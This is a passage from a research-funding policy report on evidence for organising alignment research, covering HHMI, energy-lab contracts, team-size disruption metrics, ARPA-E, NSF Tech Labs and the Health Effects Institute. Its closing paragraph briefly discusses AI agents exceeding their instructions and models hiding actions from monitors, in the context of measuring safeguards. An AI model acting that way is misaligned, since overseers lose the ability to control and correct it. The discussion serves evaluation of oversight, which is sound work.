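Two American funders support life scientists in different ways. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, usually funds a specific project for three to five years, and its reviewers want to see preliminary results first. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, chooses people to fund and lets them change the direction of their research. Its investigators stay at their universities and typically have five years before their first review. If HHMI does not renew an investigator,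 it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other money.

HHMI picks scientists who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, therefore compared 69 HHMI investigators from the mid-1990s with 348 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, after leaving out people whose records had no close match in the other group. They estimated each prize winner's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record and gave more weight to those with a higher chance, so a winner with a 50 per cent chance counted 19 times as much as one with a 5 per cent chance. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after the appointments.

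HHMI appointments raised the number of papers investigators published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. The investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least cited earlier work. This increase in failures is easier to explain if they were taking bigger risks than if HHMI had simply picked rising stars.

HHMI offered several things at once, including generous budgets, so a government with a fixed budget cannot assume that longer grants alone would have the same effect. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH scientists. They argue that incentives explain much of the difference between the two groups, partly because the HHMI investigators moved into newer topics. They also question how easily anyone could expand a programme that admits only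 exceptional scientists.

HHMI usually chose people who had run their own laboratories for several years and were close to a tenure decision. Alignment has fewer such people to choose from. The safety researchers who scored proposals for the *TASTE* study had at most four years of experience. The benefits of HHMI appointments also took four to five years to appear. That is a long time in AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only about four years before December 2026.

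Even so, the study is a reason to be cautious about very short grants for foundational work, since a one-year Catalyst Grant ends long before a benefit of this kind could appear. HHMI dropped about 16 per cent of investigators at the first review and 28 per cent at the second, and only the second decision clearly depended on what they had achieved. An alignment funder could use the same arrangement for theorists, with an early review of whether they are trying something new and a later one of whether it worked.

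### Incentives at the American energy laboratories

The proposed National AI Laboratory would be an FFRDC, a government laboratory run by a contractor. In *Reinventing public R&D*, Jaffe and Lerner (2001) studied 23 Department of Energy centres of this type. In the 1980s Congress told federal laboratories to help companies use their inventions, and made it easier to patent and license them. Jaffe and Lerner compared these centres before and after 1987, when the department began to take the new policy seriously.

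They put the increase in patents at about 50 per cent, but their estimate is on a logarithmic scale and converts to about 67 per cent. Successful patent applications rose from about 200 in 1981 to over 450 in 1993, although the laboratories' research spending fell. The new patents were also cited at least as often as earlier ones. Universities also patented more in the same period, but the average quality of their patents declined.

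Management seemed to matter too. Laboratories run by universities had more patents than the others, and laboratories that worked on many technologies had fewer. This evidence is weaker than the comparison over time, because the 23 laboratories differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate one cause.

The laboratory in Idaho is an example of how a contract can encourage a laboratory to commercialise its technology. In 1994 a group led by Lockheed won the contract to run it, and gave up several million dollars in fees in return for a share of licence income. The group's share started at 20 per cent and rose to 35 per cent as income grew. Annual licence income rose from $7,000 in 1992 to $343,000 in 1997, and the number of new companies based on the laboratory's technology went from none to seven.

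In 1998 the department nevertheless decided not to renew the contract automatically. It praised Lockheed's work with industry but was worried about the company's record on worker safety and about an environmental clean-up that Lockheed had not carried out for the agreed price. Nothing suggests that the licensing bonus caused these problems, but the department's complaints were about parts of the job that the bonus did not reward.

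This difficulty would be worse for an alignment laboratory, because its most useful products may be ones it should give away. AISI's test program Inspect is valuable partly because it is free, and an operator with Lockheed's contract would have had a reason to charge for it. Jaffe and Lerner also note that repeated government reviews found the energy laboratories had never achieved the political independence that outside management was supposed to bring. The Federation of American Scientists is counting on some of that independence for its AI laboratory.

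### Small teams, large teams and a disputed index

A central laboratory can put thirty people on one problem, while a university network usually pays for many small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, give the best-known argument for keeping some teams small. They analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and used an index that asks whether a paper replaces the work it builds on. For each paper, they count the later papers that cite:

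- only the paper itself (A);
- both the paper and at least one of its references (B);
- only its references (C).

The index is (A − B) / (A + B + C). If six later papers cite only the new paper (A), two cite both it and its references (B), and two cite only the references (C), the score is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4. A positive score suggests that researchers now start from the new paper and ignore what came before. Wu and colleagues call such work disruptive, and they call work with a negative score developmental because researchers continue to cite its predecessors.

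Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for differences in subject. They concluded that science needs both small and large teams. However, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Funding small teams may therefore not be enough to produce unusual ideas, perhaps because reviewers prefer safe proposals or because a grant commits its holder to a plan.

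Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, attribute the main result to the index itself. Large teams cite more references, and a long reference list lowers the score. Suppose the paper in the example had a longer list. Of the eight papers that cite it, four might now also cite one of its references, and twelve other papers might cite its references but not the paper itself. The score would fall to (4 − 4) / 20 = 0, even though the paper's contribution was the same.

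Huang and Xie randomly removed references until teams of every size had reference lists of similar length, and found that disruption then rose with team size. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Single authors score 0.19 on average on this index, and teams of ten or more score 0.25. The new index is also much better than the old one at identifying papers that won Nobel Prizes and other honours.

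Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within weeks in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Their example is a Nobel-winning experiment that created an unusual state of matter in sodium, soon after another team had done so in rubidium. The sodium paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which fits a paper that extended someone else's discovery. It scores +0.61 on the new one, which counts minor references that later physicists had little reason to cite as heavily as the rubidium paper. Lin and colleagues also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, large teams were still more likely than single authors to produce strongly developmental work.

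Neither side has settled the question. The new index recognises prize-winning papers, which shows that it can detect important work, but important work may extend earlier discoveries rather than disrupt them. The finding that large teams produce more strongly developmental papers does not show that small teams produce more disruptive ones.

The evidence is even weaker for alignment. Computing and engineering were the main exceptions to the pattern Wu and colleagues found, probably because the data on papers covered journals but not the conferences where those fields publish most of their results. A director should choose a team's size to suit the task, since two mathematicians may be enough for a proof but a test on 77,000 people needs a much larger team.

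### Programme directors and Tech Labs

The best evidence on DARPA-style programme directors comes from ARPA-E, which applies the model to energy technology in the United States. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, by Goldstein and Kearney, compares ARPA-E's funding decisions with reviewers' scores. Directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

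Letting a director choose which proposals to fund could help in alignment, where reviewers often disagree. A committee that ranks proposals by average score would choose one with scores of 4, 3, 3 and 3 (an average of 3.25) over one with scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 (an average of 3). A director could fund the second because two experts gave it a 5. But the director may be wrong, and one person's mistake can then shape a whole programme.

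It is less clear whether the results are better. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They patented more than rejected applicants and other clean-technology start-ups, but did not clearly do better in business than the other start-ups. The comparison covers the whole agency, including its money and reputation, so it cannot isolate the effect of the directors. The directors also had an advantage that alignment lacks, because an engineer can measure whether a battery stores more energy than last year's.

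A focused research organisation is a temporary non-profit with its own staff that builds one defined tool or dataset too big for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. In 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 independent "X-Labs" that would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, according to the physics organisation AIP. That December the National Science Foundation announced a similar programme called Tech Labs, for teams outside traditional academic institutions, The Scientist reported.

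The NSF planned to choose about three subjects, possibly including AI. APS News (2026) reported that two to four teams per subject would get nine months to prepare, and one or two of them would then carry out their plans. According to a copy of the call for proposals, which uses Watney's name X-Labs, the NSF limits awards to $1.5 million for the first phase and $50 million a year for the second.

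It is too early to evaluate the teams' research, since the NSF expected to choose them only in 2026. The programme may also be too small for a convincing statistical study, because three subjects would give 6 to 12 teams at the start and 3 to 6 later. The NSF could still learn something by following the teams it turns down after the first phase, which will have had the same nine months to prepare. For alignment, the format would suit a well-defined product, such as a shared tool for examining open-weight models, better than a theory whose form nobody can describe in advance.

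### The Health Effects Institute

Statistical studies can reveal little about whether companies will accept an awkward finding. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has dealt with that problem since 1980, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry set it up to study how exhaust fumes affect health. The EPA and the companies it regulates usually contribute equally, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) records that the agency gave $25 million for 2015 to 2020. If the industry matched this, the institute had roughly $10 million a year, slightly less than Wallsten's institute would cost.

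The Health Effects Institute's sponsors provide the money, but a research committee selects and oversees the studies. When a study ends, a separate review committee examines the results, and the institute publishes the committee's commentary with them. The institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 20 people on the two committees, all from universities. Nobody sat on both, so scientists who chose a study do not later have to judge whether it succeeded.

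The institute also has many industrial sponsors. It had 24 in 1986, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), an audit for Congress, and its latest report lists 19 makers of vehicles and engines. If these 19 shared half of the budget equally, each would pay less than 3 per cent of the total, so the institute could survive if one left in anger.

Its best-known test came after the Harvard Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 Americans and linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned the study's reliability, but the Harvard researchers would not publish the participants' confidential health records. Opponents attacked the study as "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

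The institute brought in a separate team under Daniel Krewski, which could examine the records without making them public. According to the Health Effects Institute, the team first checked a sample of the original data and recalculated the results. In a sample of 250 people, it found two discrepancies in the date of death and two in the cause. Records of exposure to dust at work were less accurate, with 14 discrepancies among 249 questionnaires. The team then tried other statistical models to see whether the link between pollution and deaths would disappear.

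The link held up in the reanalysis, which the institute published in 2000. This raised the Six Cities study to a 2 for rigour on the scale used here, because people with no stake in the study had tried to disprove its finding. The reanalysis came three years too late to affect the 1997 limits, but the EPA reviews its limits periodically, so the reanalysis could still affect later ones.

### Could AI have a similar institute?

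Several conditions helped the Health Effects Institute, and AI has only some of them.

| Condition | Air pollution | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that needs the answer | The EPA has to set limits and defend them | The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, but AISI and its American counterpart rely on voluntary access |
| Sponsors with opposing interests | The EPA and vehicle makers often want different answers | Governments often want their own AI companies to succeed |
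| Many companies | 19 vehicle and engine makers in 2025 | A handful of leading developers |
| A question that lasts | Fine particles affect the body much as they did in 1993 | Developers replace models within months |
| An outcome everyone accepts | Deaths and illness | No agreed measure of alignment |

The regulator probably matters most. Because the EPA had to set a limit, companies knew it would do so with or without good evidence. Paying for research that both sides trusted was cheaper than fighting over every study. An AI company that faces no such decision can decline to take part. The European Commission is therefore a more promising partner for an institute of this kind than the British or American government, at least until one of them gives a regulator similar powers.

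The funders' opposing interests also protected the institute in a way that rules about donors cannot. If its results had favoured carmakers, the EPA would have had a reason to stop paying, and carmakers would have had the same reason if the results had favoured the EPA. In the Alignment Project, the government that gives the grants also wants access to the donors' models, so neither the government nor the donors have much reason to complain about a result that is too favourable to the companies. Insurers or large customers might have more reason to object, and could provide some of that pressure if they paid a share of the funding.

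The method of handling confidential data would transfer most easily. For example, an independent team could help settle the dispute between AISI and Anthropic over the July cyber test by taking AISI's records, examining the weights at Anthropic, and publishing its conclusions without releasing either. Like Krewski's team, it could check the original results and then vary the analysis. It would have to finish within weeks to affect the next release, so the researchers and the access agreement would have to be in place before a dispute began.

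### What citations, patents and sales leave out

Most of the studies here judge research by things that are easy to count. Citations show how much attention other researchers pay to a paper, which is a reasonable guide to its influence on science. But a confidential report that persuades a company to repair a model may get no citations. Researchers usually cite an independent check together with the claim it tested, so the disruption index would treat the check as developmental even if it showed that the claim was false. Such checks already seem to be rare in alignment, and a funder that rewarded disruption would make them rarer.

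Patent counts are a worse guide. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others using an invention, while a safety method does most good when every developer uses it. Neither Inspect nor the debate theorem would add to the count unless someone patented part of it. A laboratory could also raise its count by working on commercial products and neglecting safety altogether.

Fraunhofer's clients sold more after commissioning research, which is a benefit for a manufacturer, but an alignment institute can do its job well and reduce a developer's sales. If the institute finds a serious flaw and the developer delays its model for three months, the developer will probably sell less, and a study based on sales would count the institute's work as a failure.

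In its accountability studies, the Health Effects Institute also measures something closer to its purpose, namely whether a policy reduced pollution or improved health. According to the institute, Perry Hystad of Oregon State University and colleagues found in one such study that short-term local measures against traffic congestion had little apparent effect on harmful birth outcomes, whereas national rules on exhaust emissions had probably reduced them.

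An alignment institute could do the same for safeguards, for example by comparing how often AI agents exceed their instructions before and after a company introduces live monitoring. Monitoring would also reveal incidents the company had previously missed, so the recorded number might rise while the true number fell. The institute could correct for this by applying the new monitor to stored records from the earlier period. It would still learn little about disasters that have not happened yet, or about models that can hide their actions from the monitor.
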